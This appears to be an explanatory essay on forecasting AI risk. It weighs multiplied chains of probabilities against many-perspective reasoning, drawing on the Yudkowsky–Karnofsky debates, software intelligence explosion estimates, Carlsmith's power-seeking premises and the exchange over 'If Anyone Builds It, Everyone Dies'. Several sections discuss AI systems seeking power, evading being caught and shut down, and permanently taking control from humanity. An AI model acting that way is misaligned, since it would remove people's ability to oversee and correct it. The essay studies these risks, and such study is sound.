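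AI projects could resemble either case. If their systems are too different to share improvements and the leaders keep their methods secret, a seven-day lead could be decisive in a very fast takeoff. If the systems are similar and companies sell or publish their discoveries, the whole industry may advance together. Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single project pulling ahead, but Hanson's arguments and the faster progress of open-source chess programs that shared their methods had made him take the second possibility more seriously.

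### Following the chain to a decision

Suppose a funder uses sequence thinking to decide whether to spend $10 million on AI safety research. She gives the first two steps a 90% chance each and the steps about returns and bottlenecks a 50% chance each, assuming each time that the earlier steps hold. Multiplying these gives a fast takeoff about a 20% chance. If she also gives one project a 40% chance of pulling ahead, the whole chain has about an 8% chance.

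She thinks a fast takeoff would have a one in four chance of killing everyone, whether or not one project leads it. She guesses that her grant would reduce this danger by one part in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, the grant would save about 4,000 lives on average, at $2,500 each. If her best alternative is a vaccination charity that saves a life for $5,000, she funds the safety research.

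But if she had given the step about returns a 20% chance instead of 50%, the cost would have been about $6,200 per life, and the vaccines would have been more cost-effective. She at least knows which step to investigate next. Her estimate of the grant's effect is even more of a guess, though, and she can't learn the real effect from research on how AI improves itself.

### The chain as one perspective among several

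A cluster thinker with the same $10 million considers the whole chain, including its 20%, alongside other ways of looking at the question.

| Perspective | What it suggests | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The takeoff argument | AI could outrun society within months or a few years | Several steps are guesses |
| The history of growth | Growth can jump to a faster pace, but the gains spread widely | There were few jumps, and human minds produced the recent ones |
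| Expert opinion | The danger deserves attention, but experts disagree about the speed | Many experts rely on the same arguments and data |
| The record of long-range predictions | Detailed stories about the future deserve suspicion | A wrong story can understate a change as well as exaggerate it |

The funder could cap the takeoff argument's weight by letting it control no more than a quarter of his budget. He would then spend up to $2.5 million because of it, whether the calculation showed 4,000 lives saved or 4 million. He might spend more if the other perspectives also favored safety research. This makes his decision less sensitive to the step about returns, but the decision now depends on the cap, and he has no way to calculate whether a quarter is right.

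Yudkowsky objected to treating historical cases as votes for or against a fast takeoff. Chess programs, chips, human brains and economies have improved at different rates, but those facts don't contradict one another. He wanted a single causal model that explained all of them and could then be applied to AI. If he is right, a cluster thinker who weighs fast cases against slow ones is discarding evidence about why the rates differ. But nobody had such a model in 2013, and Yudkowsky presented building one as an open problem.

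He also applied an argument by the economist Robert Lucas to the history of growth. American economists had observed a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed stopped, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that a trend may not survive a change in whatever produces it. The argument supported Yudkowsky's 2008 reply to Hanson about extrapolating from eras in which the human brain stayed the same.

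A cluster thinker can respond by giving growth history less weight. But he is then using a causal model to decide how much to trust a perspective he included to avoid relying on causal models. This seems unavoidable, and it means the perspectives in the table are less independent than they look.

Yudkowsky also complained that his view was being examined more closely than the alternative, a problem related to what he later called the multiple-stage fallacy. He had defended the takeoff argument at length, so readers could see every place where it might fail. The view that growth will continue much as before sounds simpler only because few people have spelled out what it requires. For example, either AIs must remain worse than humans at research, or research must become steeply harder.

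### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

Both styles came up in practice when the Singularity Institute asked for money. In 2012, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend the institute. He had long stayed out of the technical argument because he thought others were better qualified. After many conversations with the institute's supporters, he decided his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings.

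He summarized the institute's case as a chain of claims. An AI vastly more intelligent than people might arrive within 20 to 100 years. It would pursue some goal, and nobody would be able to stop it. The goal would be disastrous unless the AI's designers took great care, so somebody had to work out in advance how to build an AI with a safe goal, which the institute called a "Friendly" AI.

Karnofsky objected that this scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". He thought it required a sudden jump to general AI, whereas computers were already overtaking people in one area after another. Specialized AI might therefore change the world, or safety research itself, so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He was over 90% confident that the institute's distinction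 between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

His other main objections also concerned particular steps. He thought an AI could work as a tool, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. He was also more pessimistic than the people he was criticizing about what would happen if the institute built a powerful AI with a supposedly safe goal. He expected disaster with a probability of over 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

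All of this is close to sequence thinking. He also gave other kinds of evidence, such as the institute's lack of impressive endorsements and achievements, and a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its yearly budget was $541,080. These were reasonable points against a donation, but the theft has no bearing on how fast AI will improve. A cluster thinker deciding whether to fund an organization can easily end up with many reasons but few about the danger itself.

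### The replies that the case needs less

People had already argued about how conjunctive the case was. Muehlhauser had written in a draft that an intelligence explosion could come about in many ways, just as eyes evolved by many routes. A 2011 LessWrong post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, replied with an example. Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine, which makes a purchase seem likely, but in every case she also needs money and the shop has to be open. Similarly, every route to an intelligence explosion requires self-improvement to bring sufficient gains, so adding routes won't help if it doesn't.

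A commenter answered that any claim can be put in either form. Karnofsky had made a similar point in a 2011 interview, saying that any prediction can be made to sound like an endless list of conditions. His objection is therefore strongest where he named a specific condition that might fail, the sudden jump.

In reply to the 2012 critique, Muehlhauser said that the case for safety research didn't depend on a fast takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, that there are ways to improve the odds that they will, and that hardly anyone was working on those ways. He added that the change could be sudden even without an intelligence explosion. If computers became powerful enough before anyone knew how to program general AI, the first successful program could be copied billions of times.

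In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky responded to the proposal to build AI as a tool by arguing that a tool that plans better than any human must still model the world and its user, and that its suggestions could go badly wrong. Deciding whether it was safer than other designs would take the same specialists the institute wanted to train. If the tool never modified itself, those specialists would have one less problem to solve, but most of their work would remain.

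These are good replies to the charge that safety research needs many things to go right. But they work by removing the fast takeoff from the argument, so they give no reason to think one is more likely. Karnofsky agreed that his criticisms had less force against an institute with such a broad mission, though he thought a broader mission called for a more impressive organization.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also reasoned differently. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser said he probably had a wider spread of reasons than Yudkowsky for turning the institute towards technical research. These included that technical work attracted very able people and got more attention from universities. Both men wanted the institute to do the same work, so it was impossible to tell from its strategy which style of reasoning had produced it.

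### The conversation of January 2014

Five months before Karnofsky published his distinction, he discussed the risk of human extinction with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He agreed that self-improving AI could be highly disruptive and that people should look into it, but he disagreed about how much anyone could know in advance. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," he said, whereas the record of simply doing good was really good. He argued that people had made the world richer and safer mostly without planning for the distant future, and he expected a richer and more peaceful world to handle new dangers better.

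Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He could imagine poor countries catching up with rich ones and charities multiplying, until one night an AI underwent an intelligence explosion and none of that progress mattered. Muehlhauser worried that economic growth would speed up AI more than safety research, because many people can work on AI at once while safety problems have to be solved one after another. The disagreement about growth therefore depended on the takeoff argument. The past benefits of general progress, which Karnofsky cited, are much less reassuring if that progress brings one particular danger closer than if it makes every danger easier to handle.

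Karnofsky was already limiting the weight of uncertain arguments. When two views of the world disagreed about how many lives a project would save, he gave them closer to equal weight. Yudkowsky objected by imagining a lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. Each ticket does $10 of harm on average, but people who consider only the probability of a loss, and not its size, will keep buying them.

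Karnofsky replied that he treated robust probabilities differently from shaky ones. The lottery's odds are known exactly, so he could let the size of the loss count in full. This answers the lottery example but not the worry behind it, since some real dangers may have odds that nobody can establish in time. Yudkowsky added that the issue didn't trouble him much for AI, to which he gave a probability of over 50%.

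Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky trusted one piece of outside evidence, Hanson's attempt to predict the next jump in economic growth from earlier ones. Karnofsky thought it relied on about three data points, and Yudkowsky remembered about five.

Karnofsky then said he also differed from Yudkowsky in thinking that general AI, if it came, was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing", a view he later changed. When Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of AI might explain the whole disagreement, Karnofsky said it was possible. If so, their styles of reasoning mattered less than either had supposed. Karnofsky could have kept weighing many perspectives and still made AI a much higher priority if he had come to share Yudkowsky's view of it.

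### Measuring the returns to research

In 2013 Yudkowsky could only argue about k in general terms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, tried to estimate something similar for AI software. They work with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They asked whether AI could improve itself rapidly on existing chips, just by finding better algorithms.

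The answer depends largely on a number called r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. To double the software's efficiency, the total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But once the software is twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. So

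time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table shows how long it would take to make the software about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) if the first doubling took three months.

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
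|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months |

This simple version ignores physical limits and assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. Even so, it shows why people can agree that discoveries get harder and still disagree about a takeoff. In every row, each doubling requires more research than the last, but a takeoff depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the required research grows.

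Eth and Davidson found that past evidence on AI algorithms is compatible with an r high enough for progress to accelerate. This strengthens the step about returns and gives the reader a number to dispute. It isn't a separate argument for a fast takeoff, because r would hardly matter if AI couldn't do the research. It gives a cluster thinker a reason to slightly raise the limit on how much weight the whole chain of reasoning can have.

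Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added estimates of the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the limits of software, and how much is lost when many copies work in parallel. The initial speed-up matters because AI could bring a burst of progress even if r is below 1. They gave a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. They measured a year of progress by the recent rate from chips and software together, but in the explosion all the progress would come from software.

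This paper and the first don't count as two independent pieces of evidence, because both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). A mistake in those estimates would affect both papers.

Davidson and Houlden called their model extremely basic and put little faith in its exact numbers. Davidson later accepted that their range for the limits of software was much too narrow, and that a wider one would make really dramatic explosions more probable. A sequence thinker would consider the argument more important because the wider range adds some enormous outcomes, while a cluster thinker would give it less weight because the change shows that the model is less robust.

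### Chips and experiments

AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing an algorithm often requires a lot of computing power. Suppose researchers spend a third of their time waiting for experiments, and nothing can shorten the wait. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go only three times as fast.

Eth and Davidson replied that the length of the wait isn't fixed. Better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so each round of progress could make the next round of tests require less compute. If experiments shrink as fast as the rest of the work, they never limit the pace of progress.

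This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that experiments will always take as long as they do now. But companies often use efficiency gains to train more capable systems instead of finishing sooner, and some ideas may have to be tested at full scale. Eth and Davidson themselves described these workarounds only as possible. Their reply makes the step about bottlenecks more plausible, but it isn't a new reason to expect a takeoff.

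*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even if software stops improving, AI could help design better chips and then help build more of them. The paper says these processes might start more gradually but could eventually become very fast. A fast takeoff therefore does not depend entirely on r for software.

An intelligence explosion that involved the whole chip industry would avoid the doubts about software, but it would also make Yudkowsky's last step, that one project pulls ahead, less likely. Davidson and colleagues expected this kind of explosion to spread power across many countries or companies, whereas they expected one in software alone to concentrate it in a single country or company.

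### AI's share of AI research

There is already some evidence for the first step. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to write code, analyze research papers and generate training data. AI systems then struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks, but Eth and Davidson thought later systems might handle the whole process, from choosing research questions to testing and refining new AI systems.

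Each task that AI takes over strengthens the claim that it will come to do most AI research. But the funder who followed the chain had already given that claim a 90% probability. Raising it to 97% would increase her probability of a fast takeoff only from 20% to 22%, while new evidence that raised the step about returns from 50% to 70% would increase it to 28%. Progress in automating AI research may therefore change her view of when a takeoff could start more than her view of whether it will.

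The same progress also gives a cluster thinker a partly separate argument. If AI takes over more and more research, it could speed up progress and leave society less time to prepare, even if r is below 1 and no project pulls ahead. The people who predicted this step did so long before there was any sign of it, so their model also deserves slightly more trust. A cluster thinker should remember that both points rest on the same evidence.

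AI could do part of the research and still be far from starting a runaway process. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only a third faster. The second step of the argument also depends on how much AI's work improves the next system's ability to do research, which AI's share of the work doesn't measure.

If a thousand fast AI researchers keep trying the same ideas, they will make less progress than their number suggests, and software will improve more slowly than in the simple calculation with r. But designing AI systems may suit machines better than many other kinds of research, because a program can often test thousands of variations and keep the best one.

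## Does multiplying the steps of a long argument make it look too improbable?

The funder who followed the takeoff argument multiplied her four probabilities and got about 20%. An estimate like this can be too high or too low. A detailed story often sounds more likely than it is because each part seems to explain the next, but splitting it into stages and giving each a cautious probability can make it look much too unlikely.

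### Why detailed stories sound likely

The probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than the probability that either one is true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule, and called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda, who had majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each answer resembled Linda rather than how probable it was.

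Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes a Cold War experiment in which one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, presumably because an invasion would explain why relations were suspended. Neither group saw the other's question, so the first group can't have taken its question to mean a suspension without an invasion. Yudkowsky advises readers to count the details in their favorite futurist's predictions.

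The usual remedy is to estimate the probability of each part separately and multiply. Yudkowsky later came to think this often does more harm than good.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%.

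Yudkowsky criticized this reasoning on Facebook in early 2016, when Trump had already passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two. Bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%, which Yudkowsky took to mean roughly a 90% chance of collecting the remaining delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention.

He had once called this kind of mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" but renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy. In his account it has three parts:

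- People multiply the wrong probabilities. The number for each stage should assume that every earlier stage has already happened. Even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because imagining that Trump has won the early primaries changes their view of him much less than watching him win them.
- People forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so that not every listed stage has to happen. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.
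- People avoid extreme probabilities. Anyone unwilling to go above 90% will give a ten-stage event at most a 35% chance, even if it is nearly certain. A skeptic also has a motive to list more stages.

The last problem is worst for people who have read a lot about overconfidence. Without the markets, probabilities of 90% and 80% for Trump's final stages would have sounded reckless.

Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver mainly blamed the failure on the lack of a statistical model, because his team had simply turned "subjective odds" into percentages. The current nomination process dates only from 1972, so there was little data to build a model from. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as saying that a single event is a poor test of a probabilistic forecast, but that the early forecasts were overconfident.

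Silver now thought that 10–12% would have been a fair starting estimate. A simple rule, which puts the chance of success after n failures and no successes at 1/(n + 2), gives nearly the same range. Silver counted six to eight earlier candidates like Trump, none of whom had won, so the rule gives 10% to 12.5%. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Sam Wang (2016), who ran a rival forecasting site, thought the new figure was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment but low enough to keep him credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

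If 10–12% was reasonable, the stages made Silver's forecast five or six times too low. But Trump would still have been a long shot, so his victory surprised people who hadn't used stages. The case shows how the mistake can happen, but it is weak evidence about how often it does.

### When the stages share a cause

The first mistake can have a very large effect. If an outcome needs five stages and each has an independent 50% chance, the probability of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

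Now suppose the forecaster is unsure what kind of world he lives in. In a favorable world every stage has a 90% chance, and in an unfavorable one every stage has a 10% chance. He thinks the two worlds equally likely. Each stage, considered alone, still has a 50% chance, but

probability of all five = ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

The answer is almost ten times higher because each success is evidence that the world is favorable. The chance that it is favorable rises from 50% to 90% after one success and to nearly 99% after two.

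| Stage | Chance considered alone | Chance if all earlier stages have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 3% | 30% |

Trump's chances were better if Republican voters really wanted him. Silver's numbers would have been right only if winning the early contests had been no evidence that they did.

Multiplying the conditional numbers in the right column is correct, and the mistake is to multiply the numbers in the middle column instead. Shared causes can also make a long chain less likely. For example, a company that wins its first customers by selling below cost may be less likely than other companies to make a profit later, so multiplying the separate chances of winning customers and making a profit would give too high an answer.

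### Kaufman's defense

Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy came from the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had broken down the chance that cryonics would work into a long list of things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called this "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a revived person as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out alternative routes because he knew of only one that was at all likely. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability had to be for him to sign up.

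Kaufman admitted that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later obstacles smaller. Few people could trace such effects through some thirty estimates.

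But Kaufman also said multiplying works well when businesses predict what share of visitors to a website will buy something. If 40% of visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, then 2% of visitors buy it. Kaufman said such estimates aren't perfect but are much better than guessing the final figure directly.

The method works there because the business can measure each rate among the people who got through the previous step, which gives it the conditional probabilities that multiplying requires. Nobody has such measurements for the later stages of AI risk, so Kaufman's example supports the arithmetic more than it supports anyone's guesses about AI.

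He also noted that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of the method failing, one of them disputed, and he asked for more cases of either kind. Without them, "fallacy" is a strong word for what may be an occasional mistake.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered the danger that AI systems will seek power for themselves and permanently take it from people. His argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. It doesn't require a fast takeoff.

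He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
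| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's original estimate, in April 2021, was about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%.

He had already listed most of Yudkowsky's worries. He acknowledged that he might not have imagined vividly enough that the earlier premises were true, that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He would have added a percentage point or two for that last possibility. But he warned that compressing an argument into very few premises, or just guessing the probability of the conclusion, can hide how much the argument assumes. Someone who says "AI will probably take over" may not have noticed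 that this requires people both to build dangerous systems and to fail to contain them.

Carlsmith also reported that his estimate was unstable, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for every premise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His later change from 5% to above 10% was well within the wider range.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that anyone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate lies between those figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method of multiplying steps.

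Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a shorter version of the argument. Its three premises had probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. If he had been pulled towards 50% at every step, the shorter version should have given a higher answer. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises, so their agreement shows little. A better test would give the long version to one group of people and the short version to another, as in the experiment about Poland.

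Soares tried both versions on himself. His quick estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. His estimates for the six premises came to 69% overall, although he hadn't changed his mind about anything in between. He took this as a sign that he was making the mistake too. The gap is small because he was nearly certain of most premises. Splitting a stage lowers the total much more when a person is unsure of its parts.

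He also thought that passing the early stages should make the later ones much more likely. If the first few steps that somebody named in advance do happen, then whatever led that person to name them was probably sound, so the remaining steps deserve more trust.

Carlsmith agreed with this but thought it depends on the argument. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires several unrelated events, so it makes sense to multiply their probabilities. Where the stages share a cause, he wanted to make that cause a separate premise. For Silver's forecast, that premise might have been "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner". For AI, he suggested a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things.

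When the steps of an argument share a cause, it is better to multiply them within each scenario and then average the results than to multiply their overall averages or refuse to multiply at all. For example, suppose Carlsmith's probabilities for the third, fourth and fifth premises were averages over two equally likely worlds. In a careless world they are 70%, 95% and 70%, and in a careful one they are 10%, 35% and 10%. The averages are still 40%, 65% and 40%, but with his other estimates unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is about 12% instead of 5%. Carlsmith meant each probability to be conditional on the earlier premises, so this doesn't prove that 5% was wrong, but it shows how much a shared cause could matter if he allowed for it too little.

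He suspected that he had done so with the fifth premise. He told Soares he was thinking of raising its probability, because a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. Doubling that probability to 80% would bring the product above 10%.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about AI itself, which no rule about multiplication can settle. Soares thought warnings that caused a trillion dollars of damage would be rare, because a system able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone, and he expected society to waste any warning it got. Carlsmith thought a failure that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

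### The exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance of such a disaster at 2.6%. Max Harms, who works at MIRI on alignment, the problem of making AI's goals match what people want, wrote a long reply that presents the five stages of the blogger's argument as ways humanity might escape.

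| Way out | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods that make it safe | 70% | 30% |
| People catch it misbehaving and shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| It isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Disaster requires all five to fail, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog still called it insane to run such a risk, and thought people were more likely to die this way than in a car crash.

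He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ways out had failed. Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, but a misaligned AI might still be caught or turn out to be too weak.

Harms replied that telling yourself to condition on the earlier stages isn't the same as doing it. The second and third rows are an example. If ordinary training fails, a likely reason is that alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and then the better methods will probably struggle too. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each approach works 90% of the time, and a 25% chance that it is hard, in which case each works 10% of the time, then each approach has a 70% chance of working overall. But if the first one fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 75%, and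 the second approach has only a 30% chance of working. That change alone raises the estimate from 2.6% to 6%.

Bentham's Bulldog could answer that his second 70% already allows for this. In that case he must have thought the better methods were even more promising to begin with, and he would need to say why.

Harms particularly disliked a remark in the review about taking "the outside view on each step". He imagined someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. If they give each year a 99% chance of survival, which sounds like a sensible outside view for any one year, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%. But anyone who had lived safely alongside superintelligence until 2092 would have excellent reasons to give 2093 much better odds.

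Someone who distrusts speculative arguments in general may lower the probability of every stage for that reason, which counts the same doubt several times. Lowering each of five probabilities by a tenth lowers their product by 41%. It would be better to make the cut once, to the final probability.

Harms listed several routes to disaster as missing from the argument, namely people using an aligned AI for terrible purposes, a single rogue system that outdoes many safe ones, a gradual loss of control with no takeover, and whatever nobody has thought of. But Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of about 8%. Adding that to his 2.6% gives roughly a one in ten chance of disaster from AI, which is close to Carlsmith's revised figure, though Carlsmith didn't include misuse. The 2.6% covers fewer kinds of disaster than a worried reader would probably ask about.

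The first stage, a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, has no bearing on the book's thesis, which is about what happens *if* somebody does. Removing that stage changes the estimate only slightly, to 2.9%, but Harms objected that the 10% included the chance of a worldwide ban. The book was written to bring about such a ban, and people are less likely to get one if they treat the chance of it as a reason to relax.

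It is hard to say whether Bentham's Bulldog also chose middling numbers. Five stages at 50% each give about 3%, suspiciously close to his answer, but he argued for each number separately and none of them was 50%. Harms thought several of the ways to avoid disaster were much less promising than Bentham's Bulldog did. For example, he gave less than a 70% chance that developers would even make meaningful use of training on human feedback to build superintelligence. He later accepted that he might have read the review too narrowly, because Bentham's Bulldog may have meant current training methods in general.

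### Listing too many routes

A person can make the opposite mistake by listing many ways for a disaster to happen. If there are twenty independent routes and each has a 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one happens is about 2%. But few people feel comfortable assigning a probability as low as 0.1% to something they can easily picture. If they say 5% for each route instead, the total is about 64%. As with stages, a motivated person can keep adding routes to push the total further.

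Ignoring a shared cause overestimates the probability of a disaster that can happen by many routes, just as it underestimates the probability of one that needs many stages. Five independent routes with a 50% chance each make disaster 97% likely. If the routes are instead all 90% likely in a dangerous world and all 10% likely in a safe one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the probability of disaster falls to 70%.

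This mistake can be harder to notice, because someone can say that AI could go wrong in many ways and let the listener imagine the total probability. Real dangers also don't fit neatly into either form. A disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds by itself. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* treats Carlsmith and Soares as examples of the two forms, but points out that both are simplifications.

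Carlsmith had used both forms himself, adding a version of his argument about how things might go well, partly to check whether the gloomy wording had affected him. Soares objected that in this version any one piece of good luck was enough for survival, so cautious numbers would still favor survival. He wrote a different version, in which survival requires all of the following conditions to hold: humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research community is competent. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers, but they seem just as modest as Carlsmith's and imply a 77.5% chance of disaster.

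Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. For instance, a less competent community might solve an easy problem, and people might survive with less than 20 years. He could have made the same reply to Bentham's Bulldog about disaster, which may not require all five safeguards to fail.

A long chain of reasoning can lead to optimism as easily as to alarm. People are likely to overrate the danger of an AI takeover if they accept a vivid story about one without putting numbers on it, or if they multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for disaster to happen tends to make people underrate the danger, although the overlooked steps that worried Karnofsky would make that product too high. Soares advised writing out both chains and reconciling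 them. Someone who gets a 5% chance of disaster from one and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other has left 72.5% unaccounted for, and needs to find out which stages weren't necessary and which numbers were chosen only to sound modest.

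## What does the forecasting record say about the two styles?

Karnofsky and Sinick both thought the forecasting record favored their approach, and both cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock asked 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, for roughly 28,000 predictions about politics and economics, according to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019). He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

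### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock usually offered experts three possible outcomes, and each expert divided ten points among them. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether the things an expert rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures how well the expert separates the things that happen from the things that don't. Someone who gives every outcome a one in three chance can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination.

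Knowing more about a subject made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. The experts' style of thinking, which Tetlock assessed with a questionnaire, mattered more. He called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, piece together conflicting information and change their minds more readily. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes beat hedgehogs on both scores.

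Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs tend to give more extreme probabilities, and an overconfident person can improve their calibration just by being less sure of everything. That wouldn't improve their discrimination, so the foxes were probably using their information better as well as being more cautious.

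But statistical models beat all the human forecasters by more than the foxes beat the hedgehogs. By Tetlock's measure, even the best human forecasters accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in outcomes. Crude rules that assumed the recent past would continue accounted for a quarter or slightly more, and formal statistical models for nearly half. Cato Unbound also warns that such models tend to work well until they suddenly fail, and that economists almost never predict recessions.

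This is awkward for cluster thinking, because a rule that extends the recent past is a single outside view, and it beat people who were weighing many considerations. A cluster thinker can answer that the rule is one of the perspectives to consider and deserves a lot of weight. That is reasonable for elections and growth rates, but in a fast takeoff the rule would be wrong when accuracy matters most, even if it had been right every year before.

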